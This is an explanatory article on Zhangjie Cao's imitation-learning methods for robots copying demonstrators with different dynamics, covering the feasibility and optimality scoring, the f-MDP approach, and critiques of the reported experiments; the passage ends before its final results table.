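# Zhangjie Cao on imitating demonstrators whose dynamics differ from the learner's

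## Why can copying another robot's movements go wrong?

Imitation learning trains a robot on recorded demonstrations of a task, so nobody has to program the movements or write a reward by hand. Most methods assume that the demonstrator and the learner move in the same way. When they do not, some demonstrations show movements that the learner cannot make, and trying to copy them can cause a collision.

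*Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics* (Cao, Hao and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a bookshelf. An arm with seven degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving, has recorded many ways of placing a book on the empty left side of a shelf without touching the books on the right. The owner later buys an arm with only three degrees of freedom and wants to reuse the recordings. The simpler arm can follow the paths that pass over the standing books. Other paths go around them, and because the simpler arm can move only within a single plane, it may hit the books if it tracks one of these paths as closely as its joints allow.

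Zhangjie Cao worked on this problem as a doctoral student at Stanford University, advised by Dorsa Sadigh, and submitted a thesis in December 2022. The main ideas are in two papers from 2021. The first is *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics* (Cao and Sadigh, 2021), and the second is the bookshelf paper. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, paid for part of the work, but both are robotics papers with no argument about AI risk.

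### The formal setting

Both papers model a robot and its surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard description of decisions made one step at a time. An MDP has six parts, $\langle S, A, p, R, \rho_0, \gamma \rangle$. $S$ is the set of states, such as the possible positions of an arm and nearby objects. $A$ is the set of actions, such as motor commands. The function $p(s, a, s')$, called the "dynamics" here, gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. $R$ is the reward for each step, $\rho_0$ is the distribution of starting states, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

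A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its expected return is the discounted reward that it earns on average:

$$\eta_\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, s_{t+1})\Big]$$

An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

The demonstrator, whose behaviour is recorded, and the imitator, which learns from the recordings, each have their own Markov decision process (MDP). Cao and Sadigh assume that the two MDPs share the same state space, starting states and reward, but may have different actions and dynamics. They also assume that the reward depends only on the change of state, not on the action that produced it, so the reward for putting a book in the empty space is the same whichever arm put it there.

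The shared state space is the most demanding of these assumptions. Cao's thesis, *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations* (2022), defends it with the example of camera images, which can show either arm and its surroundings. Images give the two robots a common format, but they do not guarantee any common states, because a differently built arm could never produce the same picture. The robot experiments avoid this difficulty because their 3-DoF arm is the same Franka Panda arm with some joints disabled, so a given gripper position means the same thing in both sets of recordings.

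Cao also assumes that once the demonstrations the imitator cannot come close to reproducing are removed, the rest contain enough information to learn an optimal policy. If every bookshelf demonstration went around the stack, the 3-DoF arm could not learn to go over it, however the demonstrations were selected.

The imitator has to ignore the recorded actions because its own may differ from the demonstrator's. A command for seven joints has no meaning for an arm with three. Even two robots that accept identical commands can respond to them differently. *State Alignment-based Imitation Learning* (Liu, Ling and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a maze where a slow robot cannot execute a fast robot's actions, but the fast robot's recording still shows the way through. Both of Cao's papers therefore treat a demonstration as a trajectory, a sequence of states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$, and train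 the imitator on the steps between them.

### Generative adversarial imitation learning

This kind of training usually starts from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon (2016) introduced. GAIL trains two neural networks, a policy and a discriminator $D$, against each other. The discriminator takes a state and an action and estimates the probability that the pair came from the imitator rather than the demonstrations.

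Training goes in rounds. The imitator acts for a while, and the discriminator learns to separate its state-action pairs from the demonstrated ones. A reinforcement learning step then adjusts the policy to earn more of the reward $-\log D(s,a)$, which is high wherever the discriminator takes the imitator for the demonstrator. Leaving out a term that keeps the policy varied, the objective is

$$\min_\pi \max_D \; \Big( \underset{\text{demonstrator}}{\mathbb{E}}\big[\log\big(1 - D(s,a)\big)\big] \; + \; \underset{\text{imitator}}{\mathbb{E}}\big[\log D(s,a)\big] \Big)$$

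where the first average runs over the demonstrated pairs and the second over the pairs that the policy $\pi$ produces.

This procedure brings the imitator's occupancy measure closer to the demonstrator's. A policy's occupancy measure is how often, with discounting, it visits each state-action pair. Ho and Ermon build on an earlier result that each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so an imitator that matches the demonstrator's measure also recovers its behaviour. Their theory uses one dynamics function for both, so the imitator can always produce the demonstrator's occupancy measure.

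Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, adapted GAIL to recordings without actions. Their discriminator classifies transitions $(s, s')$ instead of state-action pairs $(s, a)$, and the rest of the procedure stays the same. This changes the goal slightly, since the imitator should now have the same effect on its environment as the demonstrator but can use different actions. Cao and colleagues use this state-only form for the last stage of training in their simulated locomotion tasks.

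An imitator that learns only from states doesn't need to have the same commands as the demonstrator, but the two robots' dynamics must still be compatible. How often a robot moves from $s$ to $s'$ depends on its dynamics $p$ as well as its policy $\pi$. If none of the imitator's actions lead from $s$ to $s'$, no policy can make that transition.

It is less clear how much harm this does. With a perfect discriminator and unlimited data, a transition the imitator can never make would never earn it reward, so it could not by itself pull the policy off course. Real discriminators are neural networks, which tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs. A high reward for the path around the books can therefore raise the reward for similar movements that the 3-DoF arm can make. An impossible path may also begin with possible steps, in which case the imitator is rewarded for starting a route it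 cannot finish.

The published evidence is also mixed. Gangwani and Peng (2020), in *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, found that existing imitation methods performed worse when the demonstrator's and learner's dynamics differed. *AMP* (2021), a paper on animating simulated characters from motion clips, notes that a character may be physically unable to reproduce a human actor's movements exactly, but reports that a state-only discriminator still worked for a wide range of behaviours. One likely reason is that a humanoid character can approximate a person's walk and still be walking, whereas a 3-DoF arm that follows the path around the books as closely as it can may hit them.

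### Following closely and grading for quality

Liu and colleagues designed their method, SAIL, for cases where the demonstrator's and imitator's dynamics differ. It makes the imitator follow the demonstrated states as closely as it can, and it works at two levels.

Locally, SAIL uses a generative network trained on the demonstrations to predict the next state to aim for. An inverse dynamics model, which predicts the action that leads from one state to another, then turns that target into a command for the imitator's own body. Since the target is always near the demonstrated states, these commands steer an imitator that has drifted off the path back toward it. Globally, SAIL rewards the imitator for keeping the overall distribution of states it visits close to the demonstrated one. This reward matters when the imitator has strayed too far for the local network to predict a sensible target.

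In one test, the demonstrations came from a standard simulated four-legged "ant", and the imitator was an ant with front legs three quarters of the normal length. Liu and colleagues report a return of about 3,306 for SAIL, against 1,042 for behaviour cloning (plain supervised copying of actions) and −1,034 for GAIL. But with a much lighter ant, behaviour cloning scored higher than SAIL, at 4,937 to 4,335. In a maze, an ant trained on recordings of a moving point reached the far side in 80% of attempts.

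In all of these tests, the demonstrations came from a competent source and the imitator could do something close to what they showed, so following them was right. SAIL does not check whether a demonstration is worth following. When Cao and colleagues ran it on collections dominated by demonstrators with very different dynamics, it did worse than GAIL, which was not designed for differing dynamics. Their explanation, which is plausible given how SAIL works, is that SAIL keeps more strictly to the demonstrated states, including those from demonstrations that the imitator cannot carry out.

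Other researchers had already worked on choosing between demonstrations, but they addressed a different problem, demonstrators' mistakes. Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, note that people make mistakes even at things they do well. Professional basketball teams lose the ball about 14 times a game, so a robot that learned from match videos would learn the errors along with the skill. A spectator who could never play at that level can still recognise good play, so the method relies on confidence scores. For a state-action pair $x$, the score $r(x)$ is the probability that $x$ came from an optimal policy rather than one of the worse policies in the mixture. Only a small part of the data needs scores.

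Wu and colleagues offer two ways of using them:

- Two-step importance weighting imitation learning (2IWIL) first trains a classifier, on scored and unscored data together, to predict the missing scores. It then runs GAIL with each demonstrated pair weighted by $r(x)/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the share of optimal behaviour in the collection. Errors in the predicted scores carry over into the second step.
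- IC-GAIL does without the classifier. It blends the imitator's behaviour with the non-optimal part of the demonstrations, in the proportions $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, and trains until the blend matches the whole collection. In theory the two can match only if the imitator's own contribution is optimal.

In simulated tasks where about a third of the data was optimal and a fifth of it had scores, both methods did much better than GAIL on the same demonstrations. The scores came from a trained classifier instead of human judges, but the methods still performed well when Wu and colleagues added random noise to the scores.

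Neither method checks whether the imitator could perform the movements it is shown, because Wu and colleagues assume that all the demonstrations come from the same MDP. Their scores measure how well the demonstrating robot performed. This could do harm in the bookshelf task, where a 7-DoF arm that carries the book neatly around the stack deserves a high score. 2IWIL would then give that recording more weight in training an arm that cannot copy it.

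Other imitation methods had the same gap. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey of imitation from state-only recordings, lists as one of the main limitations of earlier work the assumption that an imitator can reproduce every demonstrated transition.

### What counts as feasible

Cao and Sadigh give the missing property an exact definition. A transition $(s_t, s_{t+1})$ is feasible for the imitator if and only if the imitator has some action $a$ for which

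$$p(s_t, a, s_{t+1}) > 0$$

where $p$ is the imitator's dynamics. If the dynamics are deterministic, so that each action has one certain outcome, the probability has to equal 1. A trajectory is feasible when every transition in it is. Since both robots share their starting states, a deterministic imitator can then travel the whole trajectory, one step after another, from the same beginning.

The definition is hard to check in practice because a real robot's dynamics are usually unknown and the search for a suitable action may be long. It is also too strict to be useful. A path over the books that leaves the 3-DoF arm's plane by a millimetre fails just as completely as one that goes all the way around the stack, although the first is an excellent guide and the second a dangerous one. With random dynamics, the definition is instead too lenient, because it accepts a transition that would succeed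 once in a million attempts. Both papers therefore replace the yes-or-no answer with a score between 0 and 1. The first replays each demonstration through a learned inverse dynamics model, and the second trains the imitator to follow each demonstration closely.

The thesis places infeasible demonstrations in a wider scheme. Cao divides imperfect demonstrations into three kinds:

| Kind | Recorded on | What is wrong with it | Bookshelf example |
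|---|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal | The imitator's own type of robot | The behaviour is poor | The 3-DoF arm takes a needlessly long path to the shelf |
| Cross-domain | Another robot | The body or the dynamics differ, but the imitator has a counterpart to the behaviour | The 7-DoF arm passes over the books |
| Infeasible | Another robot | The imitator has no counterpart to the behaviour | The 7-DoF arm goes around the books |

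The thesis treats each kind differently. It gives suboptimal demonstrations a lower weight. For cross-domain demonstrations, Cao learns a mapping from one body to the other, which isn't needed in the bookshelf example because the two arms already share their states. Infeasible demonstrations have no counterpart to map onto, so the best the imitator can do is give them little or no influence.

Which label fits a recording depends on the robot imitating it. The path around the books is infeasible for the 3-DoF arm but a good demonstration for a second 7-DoF arm. The kinds can also overlap, since a 7-DoF arm may take a clumsy route over the books that the 3-DoF arm could follow but should not. A collection of demonstrations is likely to hold several kinds at once. The first of the two papers starts from such a mixture: a few good demonstrations by the imitator's own type of robot, many poor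 ones, and others from a robot that moves differently.

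## How did the first method choose which demonstrations to copy?

Cao and Sadigh give each demonstration in this mixture two scores between 0 and 1. The feasibility score measures how closely the imitator can reproduce the movement, and the optimality score measures how well the movement does the task. They multiply the two scores and train the imitator mostly on the demonstrations with the highest products.

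### The feasibility score

The imitator tries to replay each demonstration in simulation, and the further it strays from the recorded states, the lower the demonstration's feasibility score. The imitator needs its own actions to do this, so Cao and Sadigh first train an inverse dynamics model, $f_{\text{id}}$, a neural network that predicts the action that leads from one state to the next. They train it on the states, actions and next states recorded while the imitator moves at random in the simulator.

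Cao and Sadigh's network always outputs an action, even for a transition that the imitator cannot make. In that case they want the closest action available, and they rely on the network giving similar outputs for similar inputs. A perfect model of this kind could output "None" for infeasible transitions, but they rejected that design because it would treat a transition the imitator can almost make the same as one it cannot come close to making. The survey *Learning from Observation* describes the method as if it used the rejected design.

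The replay starts from the demonstration's first state, $s_0$. At each step the model takes the state that the imitator has actually reached, $s'_{t-1}$, and the next state in the recording, $s_t$:

$$s'_0 = s_0, \qquad a'_t = f_{\text{id}}(s'_{t-1}, s_t), \qquad s'_t \sim p(s'_{t-1}, a'_t, \cdot)$$

Here $p$ is the imitator's dynamics, so the replay $\xi'$ contains only movements that the imitator can make. At each step the imitator aims from its current position toward the recording, so it can correct earlier errors. In the bookshelf example, the 3-DoF arm should stay close to a recorded path over the books, but on a path around them the gap widens as the recorded arm swings out of the plane.

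The distance $F(\xi, \xi')$ is the mean Euclidean distance between matching states in the demonstration $\xi$ and the replay. Two thresholds turn it into a score:

$$w_f(\xi) = \begin{cases} 1 & F < d_{\min} \\[4pt] 1 - \dfrac{F - d_{\min}}{d_{\max} - d_{\min}} & d_{\min} \le F \le d_{\max} \\[4pt] 0 & F > d_{\max} \end{cases}$$

The thresholds allow for errors in the inverse dynamics model, which build up over a replay even when every recorded movement is feasible. Cao and Sadigh set $d_{\min}$ by having the imitator replay its own random trajectories and taking the smallest resulting distance.

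The upper threshold is harder to set. The largest distance in the demonstration collection would be too high, because one extreme recording could raise the limit enough to admit other impossible ones. The largest distance among the imitator's own replays would be too low and exclude nearly feasible demonstrations that it could still learn from.

Cao and Sadigh settle on a limit between these two. They replay the imitator's random trajectories again, but after every step they shift its state by a small amount $\Delta s$, no larger than a chosen bound $\delta$, and the next action starts from the shifted state. The largest distance across these disturbed replays becomes $d_{\max}$, which is roughly the worst error to expect when the imitator follows a possible path under repeated small disturbances. A larger $\delta$ gives a more tolerant score. Its value ranged from 0.0005 for a simulated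 swimmer to 0.1 for the robot arm.

One weakness is that the model is trained on random movement, which rarely resembles skilled movement. A feasible demonstration may pass through states missing from the model's training data, in which case the replay goes wrong and the demonstration gets a low score. In the thesis, Cao acknowledges that it is hard to collect enough transitions to cover all the states and actions. Cao and Sadigh suggest first training a rough policy on all the demonstrations, then using it instead of random movement to collect trajectories. They offer this as a way to save computation, but it would also partly address the weakness.

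A mean distance also does not measure the consequences of a deviation. If the arm briefly hits a book during its replay but otherwise stays close to the recording, $F$ can still be small. The optimality score would not reflect the collision, because it uses the return of the original demonstration, not the replay.

### The optimality score

The return of a demonstration, written $\eta_\xi$, is its total discounted reward. Because the reward depends only on states, returns from different robots are comparable. Cao and Sadigh assume that each demonstration's return is known but the reward function is not.

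Ranking demonstrations by raw return would favour easy starting positions. Suppose a car earns a reward for reaching a goal and loses a little for every step. A car that starts beside the goal will get a high return almost regardless of how it drives, while one that starts far away will get a lower return even with perfect driving. An imitator trained on the demonstrations with the highest returns would have few examples of distant starts, and might fail when it began from one.

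The optimality score therefore compares each demonstration with others that started nearby. A "rectifying function" $f_{\text{rec}}$ gives the best return among them:

$$f_{\text{rec}}(s_0) = \max \{\, \eta_{\xi'} : \xi' \in N(s_0) \,\}$$

Here $N(s_0)$ is the set of neighbours, which are all demonstrations $\xi'$ that start less than a distance $\delta$ from $s_0$ and have a feasibility score above zero. (This $\delta$ is separate from the bound on the disturbance.) Without the feasibility condition, demonstrations from a car that can turn freely might set a standard that a car limited to right-angled turns could never meet.

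The score falls as a demonstration's return drops below this standard. With the shortfall written as $g = f_{\text{rec}}(s_0) - \eta_\xi$, the formula is

$$w_o(\xi) = e^{-\frac{1}{2}(g/\sigma)^2}$$

The parameter $\sigma$ sets how quickly the score falls as a demonstration's return drops below the best. A return $\sigma$ below the best gives a score of about 0.61, and a return $3\sigma$ below gives about 0.01. Cao and Sadigh prefer this bell-shaped curve to simple rescaling between the lowest and highest returns because it removes very poor demonstrations more effectively.

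The method assumes that nearby starting states have similar best returns, which they call the neighbourhood property. They point out that an obstacle can break this assumption. If a wall separates two nearby cars, one may have a short drive to the goal and the other a long detour. The method then judges the second car against the first car's return, so even a perfect detour gets a low score.

The method can also score a bad demonstration too highly. A feasible demonstration always counts as its own neighbour, so if no other feasible demonstration started nearby, its return equals $f_{\text{rec}}$ and it scores 1, however bad it is. A small $\delta$ makes this more likely, but a large one makes the method more likely to compare demonstrations that start on opposite sides of a wall.

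### Combining the scores

The final score is the product

$$w(\xi) = w_f(\xi) \times w_o(\xi)$$

so a demonstration with a very low score on either measure has almost no influence. Every transition in a demonstration gets this score as its weight $w_i$, and training draws transition $i$ with probability $w_i / \sum_j w_j$. Cao and Sadigh sample in this way, instead of multiplying the training loss by the weights as 2IWIL does, because very large weights can make training unstable. The sampling also works with any imitation method that learns from state transitions. Their own experiments use GAIL.

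The method gives each trajectory a single score, so it cannot keep a good first half and drop a bad second half. Cao and Sadigh argue that important transitions appear in many high-scoring demonstrations, so training will sample them often anyway.

In an invented example of how the numbers combine, three demonstrations of equal length show an arm putting a book on the shelf. The thresholds are $d_{\min} = 0.1$ and $d_{\max} = 0.5$, and $\sigma$ is 40. All three started near a fourth, feasible demonstration, whose return of 100 sets $f_{\text{rec}}$.

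| Demonstration | $F$ | Return | Feasibility | Optimality | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the 7-DoF arm passes over the books, slightly outside the 3-DoF arm's plane | 0.2 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| B: the 7-DoF arm goes around the books | 0.6 | 95 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| C: the 3-DoF arm takes a clumsy route | 0.1 | −20 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

About 98% of the samples drawn from these three come from A. Return alone would have favoured B, and feasibility alone would have favoured C. The lengths matter because the weights apply to transitions, so if C were twice as long, training would draw from it twice as often.

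### The experiments

Cao and Sadigh tested the method on five tasks, with 1,000 demonstrations for each. Each set combined optimal demonstrations by the imitator's own type of robot, poorer ones by the same type, and optimal ones by a version of the robot with different dynamics. The poorer ones came from a policy that had trained for only ten rounds and ranged from random movement to nearly optimal.

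| Task | The two versions of the robot | Optimal, own type | Poorer, own type | Optimal, other version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher: a one-joint arm turns toward a target | Turns only clockwise, or only counterclockwise | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Driving: a car steers around an obstacle to a goal | Slow or fast | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Swimmer: a three-link body moves forward | Rigid back joint or rigid front joint | 1% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
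| Ant: a four-legged body runs forward | Legs swing near the x-axis or near the y-axis | 1% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Panda: an arm carries an object past an obstacle to a table | 7 DoF or 3 DoF | 1% | 49.5% | 49.5% |

In the first four tasks, each version served as the imitator once. In the Panda task, the imitator was always the 3-DoF arm, once in simulation and once on a real robot. The full method had the highest average return in all ten comparisons. Cao and Sadigh chose the proportions so that ordinary imitation learning would perform poorly, so the results show how well the method filters a difficult collection, but not how much it would help with a typical one.

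The next table gives the average return and its spread for seven of the ten comparisons. A higher return is better, so −500 is better than −900. "Best rival" is the highest-scoring method among SAIL, 2IWIL and IC-GAIL.

| Imitator | GAIL | Best rival | Feasibility only | Return only | Both scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer, rigid back joint | 20 ± 7 | 74 ± 9 (2IWIL) | 24 ± 5 | 63 ± 5 | 122 ± 13 |
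| Swimmer, rigid front joint | 12 ± 3 | 124 ± 5 (2IWIL) | 0 ± 6 | 150 ± 3 | 167 ± 6 |
| Ant, x-axis | −48 ± 8 | −46 ± 6 (IC-GAIL) | −42 ± 10 | 689 ± 648 | 1979 ± 83 |
| Ant, y-axis | 1152 ± 85 | 1532 ± 133 (IC-GAIL) | 1621 ± 94 | 1389 ± 356 | 1709 ± 412 |
| Driving, slow | −6218 ± 179 | −5189 ± 1754 (2IWIL) | −7364 ± 455 | −4812 ± 765 | −654 ± 103 |
| Driving, fast | −6232 ± 69 | −5632 ± 84 (2IWIL) | −7188 ± 845 | −5913 ± 1924 | −1429 ± 672 |
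| Real Panda, 3 DoF | −1177 ± 1156 | −876 ± 503 (IC-GAIL) | −1203 ± 412 | −902 ± 23 | −500 ± 201 |

The method has a large lead in both Driving tasks, for the Swimmer with a rigid back joint, and for the x-axis Ant. Its lead is much less certain elsewhere. For the y-axis Ant, the full method beat feasibility alone by 88 points, but its own results varied by 412. On the real Panda arm, its range of results overlaps with IC-GAIL's. Cao and Sadigh say the method leads by a large margin in both the Ant and Panda tasks, but these two comparisons do not support that.

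### What each score contributes

Using feasibility alone helped little. It scored below plain GAIL in four of the ten comparisons: both Driving tasks, the Swimmer with a rigid front joint, and the real arm. It clearly beat GAIL only for the y-axis Ant.

The make-up of the collections probably explains this. In the Swimmer, Ant and Panda tasks, 10 of the 1,000 demonstrations were optimal ones from the imitator's own type of robot, 495 were poorer ones from the same type, and 495 came from the other version. A perfect feasibility filter would keep all 505 from the imitator's own type. If it rejected everything from the other version, about 98% of what remained would be the poorer kind. A filter based on return alone would keep the 10 optimal demonstrations, but also up to 495 from a robot that moves differently.

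These counts are idealised, since some of the poorer demonstrations were nearly optimal and the imitator could probably reproduce some from the other version. They still show why using both scores can work much better than using either alone. For the x-axis Ant, the result was −42 with feasibility alone, 689 with return alone and 1979 with both. In other cases, return accounted for most of the improvement over GAIL. For the Swimmer with a rigid front joint, return alone raised the result from GAIL's 12 to 150, and adding feasibility raised it to 167.

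The Driving and Reacher experiments test something slightly different, because the best possible return in these tasks depends on the starting position. Here the "return only" version uses raw return without $f_{\text{rec}}$. It did far worse than the full method (−4812 against −654 for the slow car), which supports the argument for comparing demonstrations with their neighbours. Cao and Sadigh did not test $f_{\text{rec}}$ without feasibility, because $f_{\text{rec}}$ is defined using the feasibility score, so the separate contribution of feasibility in these two tasks is unknown.

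Cao and Sadigh also varied the mixture of demonstrations in the Swimmer task. The full method performed well at every share of optimal demonstrations from the imitator's own type that they tried, while the other methods did badly when that share was small. With enough of these demonstrations, even plain GAIL learned the optimal policy, so the scores matter mainly when good demonstrations are scarce. In a second test, they held the optimal share at 1% and varied the ratio of poorer to infeasible demonstrations, and the full method did best at every ratio they tried.

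Performance was stable over a wide range of the two settings that control how strict the scores are, $\sigma$ and the disturbance $\Delta s$. However, too large a $\Delta s$ let infeasible demonstrations through, and a $\sigma$ that was far too large or too small hurt performance badly. Cao and Sadigh tuned both settings on one version of each robot and reused them for the other.

A more serious gap is that the experiments didn't test the bookshelf problem, where the owner of a new arm has only the old arm's recordings. Every mixture included some optimal demonstrations by the imitator's own type of robot, even if only ten. The method may have succeeded largely by finding those demonstrations. None of the reported comparisons used an imitator trained on them alone, which would show how much the other robot's demonstrations added. The experiments are good evidence that the scores can pick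 useful demonstrations out of a bad collection, but weaker evidence that one robot can learn from another.

### What the method requires

The comparison with GAIL and SAIL is uneven because Cao and Sadigh's method receives the return of every demonstration, while GAIL and SAIL use no information about demonstration quality. 2IWIL and IC-GAIL are fairer comparisons because they use confidence scores, and in the Swimmer tasks 2IWIL came much closer to the full method's performance than GAIL did.

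Returns may also be hard to obtain outside a benchmark. Cao and Sadigh stress that they need only a total for each demonstration, which a person could in principle supply. But in the thesis, Cao notes that the totals require a well-defined reward function, which many environments lack. Where such a function exists, imitation may be unnecessary. Cao and Sadigh produced their optimal Reacher, Swimmer and Ant demonstrations by ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward, and anyone with the same reward and simulator could train the imitator that way. The method is easier to justify in Driving and Panda, where reinforcement learning struggled and they had to design the optimal policies by hand.

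The feasibility score requires an inverse dynamics model and an environment in which the imitator can generate trajectories. Cao and Sadigh list this as a limitation because some settings offer neither. They hoped that building known structure of the problem into the model would make it easier to learn.

Cao and colleagues identified the first method's dependence on an accurate inverse dynamics model as its main weakness, and their second paper does not use such a model. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026), which also uses an inverse dynamics model to estimate feasibility, reports that errors in the model can still make the learned policy much worse.

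## How did the second method learn what the robot can reproduce?

An inverse dynamics model trained on random movement can misjudge skilled movement, so Cao and colleagues replace it with an imitator that learns by trial and error to follow the demonstrations as closely as it can. The distance that remains between its movements and the demonstrations after training determines the feasibility score.

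The second method needs an environment in which the imitator can practise, but not its exact dynamics or reward function. It also doesn't need the return of each demonstration, because it has no optimality score. Without that score it cannot discount clumsy demonstrations, and in the experiments every demonstrator was already good at the task with its own body.

### The practice task

Cao and colleagues describe the practice as a feasibility Markov decision process, or f-MDP:

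$$M^f = \langle S, A^i, p^i, R^f, \rho_0^f, \gamma^f \rangle$$

The states $S$, actions $A^i$ and dynamics $p^i$ are the imitator's, while the reward $R^f$, starting states $\rho_0^f$ and discount factor $\gamma^f$ are new.

The simplest version tests one transition at a time. It places the imitator in a randomly chosen demonstrated state $s^d_t$, lets it take one action, and compares the resulting state $s'$ with the next demonstrated state:

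$$R^f = -f_{\text{dis}}(s', s^d_{t+1})$$

Here $f_{\text{dis}}$ is the Euclidean distance. The imitator earns the highest possible reward, 0, by landing exactly on the next demonstrated state. If it can't, its best action is the one that brings it closest to that state.

This one-step f-MDP fails when the imitator cannot reach the state where a test begins. For example, the 3-DoF arm can never reach a position halfway around the books, so it cannot practise the next step from there.

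The version that Cao and colleagues use, the trajectory f-MDP, starts only from the first state of a demonstration, $s^d_0$. The imitator can always start there, because the robots share their starting states by assumption. It then acts for as many steps as the demonstration lasts and receives a reward at each one:

$$R^f(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = -f_{\text{dis}}(s_{t+1}, s^d_{t+1})$$

Both methods try to follow a demonstration from its starting state. The first chose each action with a network trained in advance to make one step at a time. The second trains an imitator with reinforcement learning, which can accept a slightly worse step now to stay closer to the demonstration later, and the imitator gains its experience near the demonstrations. The score still depends on how well the training goes, because if the imitator is poorly trained, a demonstration it could have learned to follow will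 look infeasible.

Cao and colleagues train a separate policy on each demonstrator's recordings, so they need to know which demonstrator made each one. In the simulated locomotion tasks, they report that this training took about 500,000 steps, compared with about 70 million for the final imitation learning. If the 500,000 steps cover only one of the four demonstrators, the total is still about 3% of the final stage. For the robot arm, this training took 5,120 steps and the final stage took 25,600. Cao and colleagues call that amount of training negligible, though it is a fifth of the final stage.

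### From distance to score

After practice, the method adds up the distances between the imitator's states $s_t$ and the demonstrated ones, giving later steps less weight:

$$D(\xi) = \sum_{t=1}^{N} (\gamma^f)^t f_{\text{dis}}(s_t, s^d_t)$$

The feasibility score is then

$$w(\xi) = \exp\left(\frac{-D(\xi) - C}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $C$ is usually the highest value of $-D$ in the whole collection, so that the demonstration the imitator follows best scores 1. The parameter $\sigma$ sets how quickly the score falls as the distance grows.

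The discount factor $\gamma^f$ was 0.9 in every experiment. Without discounting, an imitator that left the path early would add more distance at every later step, and all infeasible demonstrations would score too low to distinguish those that were nearly feasible from those that were far from it.

The discount also makes the score depend mostly on how a demonstration begins. With a factor of 0.9, the first 22 steps carry about 90% of the weight in a long demonstration, and a deviation at step 50 counts for only 0.5% of its size. If the arm took 50 steps to reach the books, the paths over and around them could get almost the same score. Cao and colleagues recommend a factor closer to 1 for robots that move only a little at each step, such as a robot arm. But they used 0.9 for the arm too, and report that it worked well.

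All the transitions in a demonstration share its score, as in the first method. Scoring each step by its own distance would penalize later steps for an early error, because that error pushes the imitator off course for the rest of the path. Cao and colleagues add that GAIL and many similar methods learn from whole trajectories, so a demonstration with one impossible section is of little use to them.

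They compared different distances in only one task, a simulated swimmer. Summing the absolute differences between states worked about as well as Euclidean distance. Cosine distance, which compares the directions of two state vectors but ignores their size, did worse.

### A score that only ranks

In an invented example, the imitator has practised three demonstrations of equal length, and $\sigma$ is 0.5. The last column gives the share of training samples from each demonstration.

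| Demonstration | Summed distance $D$ | Score | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1 | 64% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.55 | 35% |
| C | 3.0 | 0.004 | 0.2% |

Now suppose the imitator follows all three demonstrations much less closely, so every distance is larger by 10. The best demonstration has a distance of 10.2 instead of 0.2, so $C$ changes from −0.2 to −10.2 and the three scores stay the same.

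The score therefore ranks demonstrations against each other, so it cannot show that all of them are infeasible. If every recorded path went around the books, the method would give the least bad one a score of 1 and train on it. Fixing $C$ at some constant would not change this, because training divides each score by the total and $C$ cancels out.

The first method could reject a whole collection of demonstrations because its thresholds came from the imitator's own movements. A user of the second method could also detect an unsuitable collection by checking the distances before training, but would need to know what distance is normal for that robot.

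### Choosing which demonstrator to ask

When there are too few useful demonstrations, someone has to record more, and the scores can help decide which demonstrator to ask. If $\bar{w}_j$ is the average score of demonstrator $j$'s recordings, the method asks that demonstrator with probability

$$p_j = \frac{\bar{w}_j}{\sum_k \bar{w}_k}$$

With two demonstrators that average 0.9 and 0.1, nine out of ten requests would go to the first.

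Cao and colleagues tested this rule on the swimmer, starting with one recording from each of four demonstrators. In the thesis, Cao plots the results for budgets of 4 to 20 recordings. The f-MDP scores led to higher returns than the first paper's feasibility score, which the second paper calls ID-Feas. They also led to higher returns than asking all the demonstrators equally often, but that difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that the selection rule helps.

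### The simulated experiments

The main experiments use four tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, two of them in two settings each. Each setting has four demonstrators. In most settings, two resemble the imitator and supply few recordings, while the other two move very differently and supply many. Cao and colleagues chose these proportions so that imitating the whole collection would not produce an optimal policy.

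| Setting | What varies | Imitator | Similar demonstrators | Dissimilar demonstrators | Recordings from each similar / dissimilar one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | Limits of the front and back joints | 100°, 10° | (100°, 12°) and (100°, 20°) | (100°, 100°) and (10°, 100°) | 50 / 500 |
| Walker2d, first | Friction of the feet | 24.9 | 19.9 and 9.9 | 0.9 and 0.7 | 50 / 500 |
| Walker2d, second | Friction of the feet | 0.9 | 1.1 and 0.7 | 29.9 and 19.9 | 10 / 500 |
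| HalfCheetah, first | Force of the front and back legs, as a share of normal | 0.01, 1 | (0.05, 1) and (0.5, 1) | (1, 0.5) and (1, 0.05) | 25 / 500 |
| HalfCheetah, second (as printed) | Force of the front and back legs, as a share of normal | 0.01, 1 | (0.01, 1) and (0.05, 1) | (1, 0.05) and (1, 0.01) | 500 / 25 |
| Hopper | Gravity | 15.0 | 20.0 and 9.81 | 5.0 and 2.0 | 50 / 500 |

The printed values for the second HalfCheetah setting do not fit the design. One demonstrator is identical to the imitator and supplies 500 recordings, and another that closely matches it supplies 500 more, so over 95% of the collection would be useful. The imitator was probably meant to have weak back legs, which would make it resemble the two demonstrators with only 25 recordings each. The thesis reprints the same values. Without confirmation of the correct values, the result for this setting is hard to interpret.

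In the other five settings, no demonstrator has exactly the imitator's dynamics. This makes them a better test of learning from another robot than the first paper's experiments, where every collection included optimal demonstrations by the imitator's own type. But some of the differences are small. The swimmer closest to the imitator can bend its back joint by 12°, compared with the imitator's 10°.

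Cao and colleagues ran each experiment five times and tested every trained policy on 100 attempts. These are the average returns and their spread in the first setting of each task:

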